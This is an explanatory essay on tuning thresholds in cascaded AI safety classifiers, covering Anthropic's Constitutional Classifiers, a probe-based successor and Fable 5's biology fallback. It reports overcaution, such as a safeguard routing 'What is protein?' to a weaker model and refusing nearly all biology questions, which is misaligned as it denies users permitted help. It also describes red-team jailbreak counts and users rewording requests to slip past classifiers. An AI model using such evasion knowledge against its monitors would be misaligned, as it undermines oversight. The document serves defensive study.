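Classifiers that reason before giving a verdict are slow and use a lot of compute, so operators who check every request often put a classifier that needs little compute in front of a stronger one. The first stage scores all traffic and passes suspicious items to the second, which makes the final decision. The system flags an item only if its score exceeds the threshold at each stage.

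Suppose the second stage catches 90% of unsafe items and flags 2% of safe ones, and its errors are independent of the first stage's. The system's hit rate is then the first stage's hit rate times 0.9, and its false-alarm rate is the first stage's false-alarm rate times 0.02.

| First stage: hits | First stage: false alarms | System: hits | System: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 85.5% | 0.1% |
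| 99% | 20% | 89.1% | 0.4% |
| 100% | 100% | 90% | 2% |

In the last row, the first-stage threshold is so low that everything reaches the second stage, so no first-stage threshold can raise the system's hit rate above 90%. The system's ROC curve ends at a false-alarm rate of 2% and a hit rate of 90%, whereas a single classifier's curve continues to the corner where it flags everything. An operator who needs to catch 95% of unsafe items has to lower the second threshold or find a better second classifier.

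As long as the scores and the second threshold stay fixed, lowering the first threshold still only adds flags, so it trades misses for false alarms. It also increases computation, because the second classifier has to check more items. Between the first two rows, the share of safe items it has to check rises from 5% to 20%.

### When both stages make the same mistakes

Both stages usually read the same text, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. For example, a nursing student's question about fatal doses may look dangerous to both. The next table gives the system's hit and false-alarm rates, assuming that the two stages' scores follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.5 within both the safe and the unsafe items. In the last column, the first stage sends the second stage everything it would flag.

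| First stage: hits / false alarms | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 | Complete overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% / 5% | 85.5% / 0.1% | 86.9% / 0.6% | 90% / 2% |
| 99% / 20% | 89.1% / 0.4% | 89.5% / 1.3% | 90% / 2% |

Correlation raises the hit rate slightly, because the two stages tend to miss the same unsafe items. It raises the false-alarm rate much more. With a correlation of 0.5, the system in the first row flags six times as many safe items as an engineer would expect from multiplying the rates. With complete overlap, the first stage saves computation but changes no verdicts. An engineer therefore has to measure the false-alarm rate of the whole system.

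### Tuning both thresholds together

Suppose the operator had originally given the first of the same two classifiers a high threshold and the second a low one. The first catches 80% of unsafe items and flags 0.5% of safe ones, and the second catches 99.7% and flags 30%. If their errors are independent, the system catches 79.8% of unsafe items and flags 0.15% of safe ones. If the operator then lowers the first threshold and raises the second to match the first row of the first table, the system catches 85.5% of unsafe items and flags 0.1% of safe ones. Misses fall by more than a quarter and false alarms by a third, although neither classifier has improved.

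This is possible because the two thresholds trade misses for false alarms at different rates. If the scores are bell-shaped and fit the figures above, slightly lowering the badly tuned system's first threshold adds more than 50 points to the hit rate for each point it adds to the false-alarm rate. Slightly raising the second threshold lowers the hit rate by less than 4 points for each point it takes off the false-alarm rate. The operator can keep improving both error rates until both thresholds trade errors at the same rate. After that, adjusting the thresholds only trades one error for the other. The retuned system is more expensive because ten times as many safe items reach the second stage.

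Joint tuning can also mislead an engineer who counts reversals between two settings. Moving two thresholds in opposite directions adds some flags and removes others, so it can produce reversals even when every score stays the same. The engineer has to compare each stage's scores separately to find out whether a classifier has changed.

### Constitutional Classifiers and their successor

Anthropic tuned two thresholds together in its first Constitutional Classifiers, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). One classifier checked the user's request, another checked the model's answer, and either could block the exchange. Language models wrote training examples from a constitution, a list of plain-language rules for what the classifiers should allow and block.

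If either of two classifiers can block an exchange, and each catches 80% of unsafe exchanges and flags 1% of safe ones, together they would catch 96% and flag about 2%, assuming their errors are independent. Raising one classifier's threshold can't remove false alarms that the other also produces. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds and chose the pair that caught the most jailbreak attempts while keeping the whole system's false alarms within set limits. For example, the classifiers could add at most half a percentage point to the false-alarm rate on WildChat conversations with several turns.

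An early prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Anthropic's chat service. A later version with the same rules refused about 1.74% and also let fewer attacks through when the researchers replayed a sample from their earlier tests. They had changed the underlying model, training data and thresholds together, so the comparison can't show how much each change contributed. The attackers had also been trying to get past the prototype, not the later version.

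Limiting compute was a major concern for Cunningham and colleagues, who developed the successor. They first replaced the separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. This increased compute by half, so they added a first stage that uses less compute. They set the second-stage threshold so that the second classifier alone would flag 0.1% of WildChat. The system can flag only items that its second stage would flag, so its rate on WildChat could not exceed 0.1%. They set the first-stage threshold low enough to pass the vast majority of known jailbreak attempts to the second stage.

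About 10% of traffic reached the second stage. The first-stage model used about a third as much compute per check as the second-stage model, but because it checked all traffic, it accounted for about 77% of the total compute. In the final system, a probe replaced the first-stage model. The probe reads activations that the protected model computes anyway, so it adds almost no compute.

When the probe's score for an exchange is high enough, the final system combines it with the second classifier's score, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45. A high probe score can make up for a lower classifier score, so the system's hit rate can exceed that of the classifier alone. Combining scores helps most when the two sources make different errors. On recorded jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores were less correlated with the second classifier's than the scores of two external classifiers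 were with each other. This comparison doesn't show whether the probe and the second classifier raise false alarms on the same safe requests.

In a month-long trial, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05% of traffic. The second stage therefore cleared about 99% of the exchanges it received.

#### Comparing the systems

The researchers paid people to look for jailbreaks in each system. They counted a single method as a high-risk vulnerability if it obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

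| System | Relative cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Cost fell very sharply, but the evidence on robustness is weaker because the counts are small. If the final system had been as vulnerable as the one in the first row, testers would have found an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time. The systems also protected different models, and the researchers replaced half of the questions partway through the series.

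Cunningham and colleagues set each classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat before comparing them, since a system can look more robust just by refusing more. Refusal rates still differed on other data. The final system refused about 39% more of its real traffic than the two-stage system without a probe, so a more cautious operating point could explain part of its lower vulnerability rate. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did, even though all of them were set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat.

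Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% in the original work to 0.05%. But the version of the old design that Cunningham and colleagues tested had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so most of the drop appeared without the new design, although the 0.38% was measured on a system with different rules, using a separate sample of 5,000 conversations.

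### Checking an answer while the model writes it

Classifying an answer only once it is complete would delay it for users, so Anthropic's systems score the text as the model produces it. They stop the answer as soon as a score exceeds the threshold, and they can't undo the stop if the rest would have been harmless. Whether they flag an answer therefore depends on its highest score so far. For a recorded answer, lowering the threshold can add a stop or make it come earlier, but it can't remove one. The usual tradeoff between false alarms and misses holds if the engineer treats the highest score as the whole answer's score.

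A longer harmless answer is checked more times, so it is more likely to get a high score by chance. Suppose each check of harmless text gives an independent, normally distributed score with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose also that a harmful answer contains one passage whose score averages 4, with the same standard deviation. The table shows the threshold that keeps false alarms at 1% of harmless answers.

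| Checks per answer | Threshold | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.33 | 95% |
| 100 | 3.72 | 61% |
| 1,000 | 4.26 | 40% |

The loss would be smaller in practice, because neighbouring pieces of text tend to get similar scores. Engineers can also reduce the loss by averaging scores. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens and used a running average in operation, so that one odd word would not stop an answer. Much shorter and much longer windows worked less well in training. A long average can dilute a short harmful passage.

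The threshold also affects how much of a harmful answer the user sees before the classifier stops it. Of two settings with the same hit rate, one may stop most answers after a sentence and the other after a page. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attempt as blocked if the classifier flagged it at any point, and they note that this may understate how often attempts succeed. A programming error outside the classifier had a similar effect during tests of the early prototype, letting users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

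### Claude Fable 5's biology classifier

When Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026, it passed most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's launch post. The next day, a reporter for the newsletter Understanding AI triggered the switch by asking "What is protein?", as described in *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* (2026). By August, Opus 5 had replaced Opus 4.8 as the fallback for biology, and Anthropic reported the 85% cut in fallbacks after rewriting the classifier's rules and retraining it.

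According to Anthropic's August post, the figure comes from the company's own testing across its products. The post doesn't include a description of the test requests, their number, or a miss rate.

Later descriptions of this change differ. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, its announcement of the next version, Anthropic applied the 85% figure only to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported 85% fewer interventions on medical or biology questions. If Anthropic's narrower description is right, the figure measures a drop in false alarms on the easiest requests. Professional biologists may have noticed little difference, since research questions still went to an Opus model.

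An invented example shows why a miss rate matters. Suppose the scores of harmless and dangerous biology requests follow equally wide bell curves with a d' of 3, and the launch threshold flags 93% of harmless requests and practically all dangerous ones. The company could cut false alarms by 85%, to 14%, in either of two ways:

| Change | False-alarm rate | Dangerous requests missed, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
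| Higher threshold, same classifier | 14% | 27 |
| Better classifier with a d' of 4 | 14% | 2 |

Someone who saw only the number of fallbacks could not tell whether the classifier had improved or had been made less cautious. The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe'* (2026) called the August change a loosening, while Anthropic said that the classifier had become better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones. Both could be correct, because a company can improve a classifier by retraining it and also move it to a less cautious operating point.

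A company can also reduce false alarms by changing what counts as unsafe. Anthropic said that its new cybersecurity safeguards for Fable 5.1 produced 60% fewer false positives, partly because users could now ask the model to find software vulnerabilities. Blocking such a request used to count as a hit but would now be a false alarm, and answering it is no longer a miss. Part of the improvement therefore came from new labels, and a fair comparison would apply the same labels to both versions.

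Anthropic has since reduced blocking again. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the company recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 in November than with Fable 5.1, including about 40% fewer for biology and 60% fewer for cybersecurity. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, but the article gives no miss rate for either version. The drop may also reflect differences in the requests users sent. The 55% figure can't simply be multiplied by the August figure, which Anthropic later described as covering only elementary questions.

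### How fallback changes the cost of a false alarm

Under fallback, a false alarm gives a safe user a weaker model's answer instead of a refusal. The threshold therefore also determines the average quality of the answers that safe users receive:

average quality = (1 − false-alarm rate) × quality of the strong model + false-alarm rate × quality of the weak model

Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 solved 52.6% of the scientific research tasks in a test and Opus 5 solved 29.0%. If a safe user's biology tasks were like these, on average about 31% would be solved at a false-alarm rate of 93%, and about 49% at a rate of 14%. The true gap between the models may be larger, because Fable 5.1 took the test with its safeguards on and some of its answers may have come from an Opus model.

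In independent tests of Fable 5, the response to a flag greatly affected the score. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, in two ways that differed only in what happened after a flag. With fallback to Opus 4.8, it got 93.2% right. When Vals AI counted every refusal as a failure, the score fell to 55.6%.

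Fallback is a poorer substitute on harder work. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it finished without switching to Opus 4.8, while the pass rate for tasks that switched was 17.6%. The switched tasks may have differed in difficulty, but Opus 4.8 passed just 15.8% of the tasks that Fable 5 finished without switching.

Fallback can justify a lower threshold because it makes false alarms less harmful. A classifier with a d' of 2 and a threshold of 3.09 flags 0.1% of safe requests and catches 14% of unsafe ones. If the weaker model's answer is worth 80% as much to a user with a safe request as the stronger model's, a false alarm does a fifth as much harm under fallback as under refusal. If 3.09 is the best threshold under refusal, then by the cost rule the best threshold under fallback is about 2.29, at which the classifier flags 1.1% of safe requests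 and catches 39% of unsafe ones.

This calculation assumes that the weaker model gives a malicious user no help. If it gives some, catching a dangerous request prevents less harm, and the best threshold is higher. The Opus models have their own classifiers to limit such help. A request that Fable 5 passes to Opus 5 can trigger another block there, so the final outcome depends on both models' thresholds.

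The weaker model's share of answers can also be higher than the false alarm rate. According to Anthropic's help page for Fable 5 and 5.1, a conversation stays on Opus after a switch unless the user changes it back, and even then the original request may trigger another switch. Suppose each harmless message has an independent 1% chance of causing a switch, and the user never switches back. The weaker model would then answer an average of about 10% of the messages in a 20-message conversation.

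These drawbacks mainly affect people who work in the restricted fields. Anthropic's early data showed no fallback in more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions, but Vals AI reported that the model refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. Security teams and life scientists can apply for adjusted safeguards, according to Anthropic's product page for Fable 5.2. If vetting makes dangerous requests rarer in this group, the cost rule supports a higher threshold for them, unless missing a dangerous request from them would also do more harm.

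## When users and training data respond to the threshold

If the same requests keep arriving, moving a threshold on fixed scores only trades false alarms for misses or the reverse. In a live service, though, a new threshold can change what users write, which errors the operator discovers, and how human reviewers judge flagged items. The old ROC curve may therefore predict error rates well on the first day but badly a few months later.

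### Users who change their requests

Suppose safe requests have a mean score of 0 and unsafe ones a mean of 2, and both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. Lowering the threshold from 1.5 to 1 should raise the hit rate from 69% to 84% and the false-alarm rate from 6.7% to 15.9%. But people whose unsafe requests no longer get through have a reason to reword them. If rewording lowers the mean unsafe score to 1.5, the hit rate returns to 69% and the extra false alarms remain. Discriminability (d') has then fallen from 2 to 1.5, although the classifier is unchanged.

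Going back to the old threshold would not restore the old hit rate unless people also went back to their old wording. With the mean unsafe score at 1.5, a threshold of 1.5 catches only 50% of unsafe requests.

People with safe requests may reword them too. The table assumes that rewording lowers a group's mean score by half a point.

| Threshold | Who rewords | False-alarm rate | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
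| 1.5 | Nobody | 6.7% | 69% |
| 1 | Nobody | 15.9% | 84% |
| 1 | Unsafe users only | 15.9% | 69% |
| 1 | Safe users only | 6.7% | 84% |
| 1 | Both | 6.7% | 69% |

If only safe users reword their requests after the operator makes the threshold stricter, the operator ends up with fewer misses than before and no more false alarms. If unsafe users reword theirs too, both error rates return to where they started, despite the extra effort.

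Which of these happens depends partly on how hard rewording is for each group. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models the problem as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier, and Contestant, who knows the classifier, can change an input at some cost before Jury classifies it. Jury wants the verdict to match the true label of the original input. Contestant receives +1 for acceptance or −1 for rejection, minus the cost of any change, so a Contestant who faces rejection will change the input to gain acceptance if the change costs less than 2.

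In Hardt and colleagues' example of spam, removing a link to malicious software defeats the purpose of the spammer's message. A nurse, by contrast, loses nothing by adding a truthful sentence about her work. A classifier could therefore hold up well when people react if it relies on features that spammers can't change without defeating their own purpose. Hardt and colleagues designed a classifier that anticipates such reactions and tested it on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network. It outperformed a standard classifier even when spammers adapted only a little. They also warn against relying on secrecy, because outsiders can often work out how a classifier behaves from its decisions.

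Safe users can also leave, which makes the false-alarm rate look better. Suppose a service receives 1,000 safe requests from biologists and 9,000 from other people, and flags 60% of the biologists' requests and 11% of the rest. Its false-alarm rate is 15.9%. If all the biologists stop using the service, the rate falls to 11%, although the classifier treats the remaining users as before.

#### Evidence from Facebook

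Reactions to moderation can also reduce harm. In *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022) studied 412 million Facebook comments from the summer of 2022. A classifier scored each comment for violence and incitement. Facebook normally hid comments that scored above one threshold, and deleted those above a higher one and warned their authors. Comments just above and just below a threshold are similar, so differences in what happened next are probably due to the intervention.

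People whose comments Facebook deleted later broke the rules less often. They also posted less at first, but only the drop in rule-breaking lasted. In threads with at most 20 earlier comments, a deletion also reduced rule-breaking by other people. Hiding a comment had small effects that were not statistically significant.

The study measured rule-breaking by how many later comments Facebook hid or deleted, so a commenter who had learned to word threats in ways the system missed would have looked like one who had stopped making them. The results also show how people react to a deletion at the existing threshold, not how they would react if Facebook changed that threshold.

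### Retuning the threshold as users adapt

A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcomes it is supposed to predict. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) reviews research on such predictions, including the special case of strategic classification. A classifier is performatively stable if retraining it on the data that result from its own use would leave it unchanged.

The same idea applies to an operator who keeps retuning a threshold. Suppose the operator in the example wants to catch 84% of unsafe requests, and people lower the mean unsafe score by half a point for every point the threshold falls. After the first change, from 1.5 to 1, the mean drops to 1.75 and the hit rate is only 77%. The operator lowers the threshold to 0.75, people adapt again, and the hit rate is 81%. The changes get smaller each time, and the threshold settles at 0.5, where the mean unsafe score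 is 1.5 and the hit rate is 84%. The false-alarm rate is then 31%, about twice the rate on the old ROC curve for the same hit rate.

If people instead lower the mean by a full point for each point of tightening, the process never settles. The hit rate falls back to 69% after every change, while false alarms rise from 16% to 31% and then to 50%. An operator who looked only at the latest data would have a good reason to tighten the threshold each time.

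### Errors that nobody reviews

An operator learns whether a verdict was right only if somebody checks it. If reviewers check only flagged items, they find false alarms but no misses. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) describes a similar difficulty with bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant would fail to return only if the judge releases that defendant. D'Amour (2025) states the core problem more generally in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, noting that the evaluation data come from the decision system people are trying to improve.

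In the service with a million requests, 1,000 of them unsafe, a classifier with a d' of 2 and a threshold of 2.33 flags about 9,900 safe requests and 371 unsafe ones. Reviewers see only these requests, so they can calculate what share of the flags are correct, but they cannot know that the classifier missed 629 unsafe requests.

The threshold also affects what the next classifier learns. If the operator trains it only on reviewed items, it learns nothing from those 629 requests. If the operator instead assumes that every unflagged request is safe, the training data contain more unsafe requests labelled "safe" than labelled "unsafe". At a threshold of 3.09, 862 unsafe requests would be labelled "safe" and only 138 "unsafe". Raising the threshold to reduce false alarms could therefore make the next classifier worse at recognising unsafe requests.

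Statistical corrections offer limited help. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard adjustments for biased samples are often ineffective against this problem. One common adjustment gives extra weight to reviewed items that resemble unreviewed ones, but if nobody reviews anything below the threshold, there may be no suitable items to weight. The method in *The Selective Labels Problem* uses differences between human decision-makers, such as lenient and strict judges, but a service that applies one threshold to everyone has no such differences to use.

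#### Sampling the unflagged items

The operator can instead have reviewers check a random sample of unflagged requests. In the example, a sample of 10,000 would contain about six misses. If reviewers found six, the operator would estimate a hit rate of about 38%, close to the true 37%, but the 95% interval would run from about 22% to 63%.

Reviewers find more misses per review if they sample more heavily just below the threshold. About 470 of the 629 misses score between 1 and 2.33, so 10,000 reviews in that range would find about 32 of them. To estimate the total number of misses, the operator divides the number found in each range by the fraction of that range reviewed. Reviewers should still sample some of the lowest scores, because requests successfully reworded to evade the classifier may end up there.

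Public reports on content moderation rarely give enough information for this calculation. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) notes that a rise in removals of hate speech could come from more hate speech, more moderation or a new policy. It proposes dividing removals by the estimated number of violations, which is the number of posts times the share that break the rules. The result is a hit rate only if incorrect removals are excluded. At a threshold of 2.33, the service in the example flags about 10,300 requests but receives only 1,000 unsafe ones, so counting every flag would give an impossible hit rate of over 1,000%.

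Users can report some of the misses themselves. *Improving Moderator Responsiveness in Online Peer Support Through Automated Triage* describes a triage system for an online support forum. Its developers worried that moderators would stop looking for urgent messages outside the system's list, so they let ordinary members mark messages as urgent. They did not measure whether moderators had become less watchful, and members' reports are not a random sample of the misses.

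### Reviewers who rarely see an unsafe item

Lowering the threshold gives reviewers more items, and a smaller share of them is unsafe. In the service above, lowering it from 2.33 to 1 raises flagged requests from about 10,300 to 159,000 and reduces the unsafe share from 3.6% to 0.5%. With the same staff, each item gets about a fifteenth of the time. Reviewers with less time can make more errors of both kinds, as people do when they lower their stopping boundaries.

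Rarity causes errors even without extra time pressure. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people searched images for a target. When the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, misses rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's routine work over nine months. Radiologists missed far more of these cancers during routine work than six radiologists did when they later viewed all 100 cases together.

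#### Criterion or discriminability

Most of the evidence suggests that when targets are rare, people mainly shift their criterion. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion was stricter by 1.80 between-participant standard deviations. Their discriminability (d') was lower by only 0.13, with a 95% interval from 0.37 lower to 0.11 higher, so a modest loss remains possible. The criterion shift may also be overestimated, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts.

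The explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) fits less neatly with a change in criterion alone. Suppose an attentive reviewer catches 90% of unsafe items and flags 10% of safe ones. If the reviewer's mind wanders on a fifth of items, and they always answer "safe" on those, they catch 72% of unsafe items and flag 8% of safe ones. The criterion (c) rises from 0 to 0.41, but d' also falls, from 2.56 to 1.99. Paying reviewers more for each hit might correct a strict criterion, but it would help less if they had not properly read the item.

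The direction of the shift can depend on feedback. Caruso and colleagues found larger shifts when people learned after each decision whether they had been right. They also describe experiments in which people who sorted items without feedback shifted the opposite way, widening a category as its members became rarer. Content moderators often judge whether a borderline text fits a policy and may seldom learn whether they were right, so they might flag more harmless items as unsafe ones become rarer. This remains a guess, because experiments that vary how often moderators see violations are hard to find.

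#### What helps, and what reaches the next classifier

Having several reviewers vote does not always reduce misses. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed judgments by students who looked for cancerous cells among images of white blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51.1% of them, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more. If seven independent reviewers each miss 30% of unsafe items, a majority vote misses only about 13%, but if each misses more than half, the vote misses more than a single reviewer would.

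Epping and colleagues also ran a field experiment on a platform where people label medical images. Cancerous cells always made up 20% of the unlabelled images. The researchers mixed in images with known answers, gave people feedback on these, and varied the share that showed cancerous cells. Raising that share from 20% to 50% reduced misses and brought the two error rates closer together. Correcting the remaining bias in the labels also improved neural networks trained on them, so a reviewer's criterion can affect the next classifier.

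*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that researchers had earlier tried seven ways to help people find rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms. Such remedies seem to move the criterion rather than improve discriminability.

#### How reviewers can reverse the effect of a lower threshold

If reviewers make the final decision, lowering the classifier's threshold can even reduce the number of unsafe items the system catches. The reviewer miss rates in this table are invented.

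| Threshold | Items to review | Unsafe items flagged | Reviewers' miss rate | Unsafe items caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 10,300 | 371 | 20% | 297 |
| 1 | 159,000 | 841 | 40% | 505 |
| 0 | 500,000 | 977 | 50% | 489 |

If the reviewers' miss rate had stayed at 20%, the last two rows would show 673 and 782 unsafe items caught. Lowering the threshold from 1 to 0 adds 136 unsafe items to the queue, and the reviewers catch 68 of them. But they miss about 84 more of the other 841 than they did at a threshold of 1, so the total caught falls by 16.

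### Short-run and long-run effects

The old ROC curve describes the short run, before users have had time to adapt. To measure what happens later, an operator can apply the new threshold to stored requests from before the change and to a fresh random sample of traffic. In the example where unsafe users reword their requests, the classifier would still catch 84% of the stored unsafe requests but only 69% of the new ones. Since the same classifier scores both sets, the gap shows that the requests have changed. The operator has to repeat the sampling over several months, because an early sample would mostly capture the short run.

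An operator could also apply the old threshold to some accounts and the new one to the rest. This keeps outside events, such as a news story that prompts many questions about poisons, from distorting the comparison. But people in one group can pass successful wordings to the other, which would hide part of the long-run effect. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues also point out that leaving some users unmoderated lets harmful content through, and that malicious users could exploit the experiment.

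Their own method avoids random assignment. An AI service's operator could likewise compare what users ask after a request scoring just above the threshold with what they ask after one scoring just below it. This would measure how individuals react to being flagged, but not how wordings spread among people who were never flagged.

The figures Anthropic has published about its safeguards do not separate these effects. For example, the drop in biology fallbacks it reported for Fable 5 does not show how users' requests changed afterwards.
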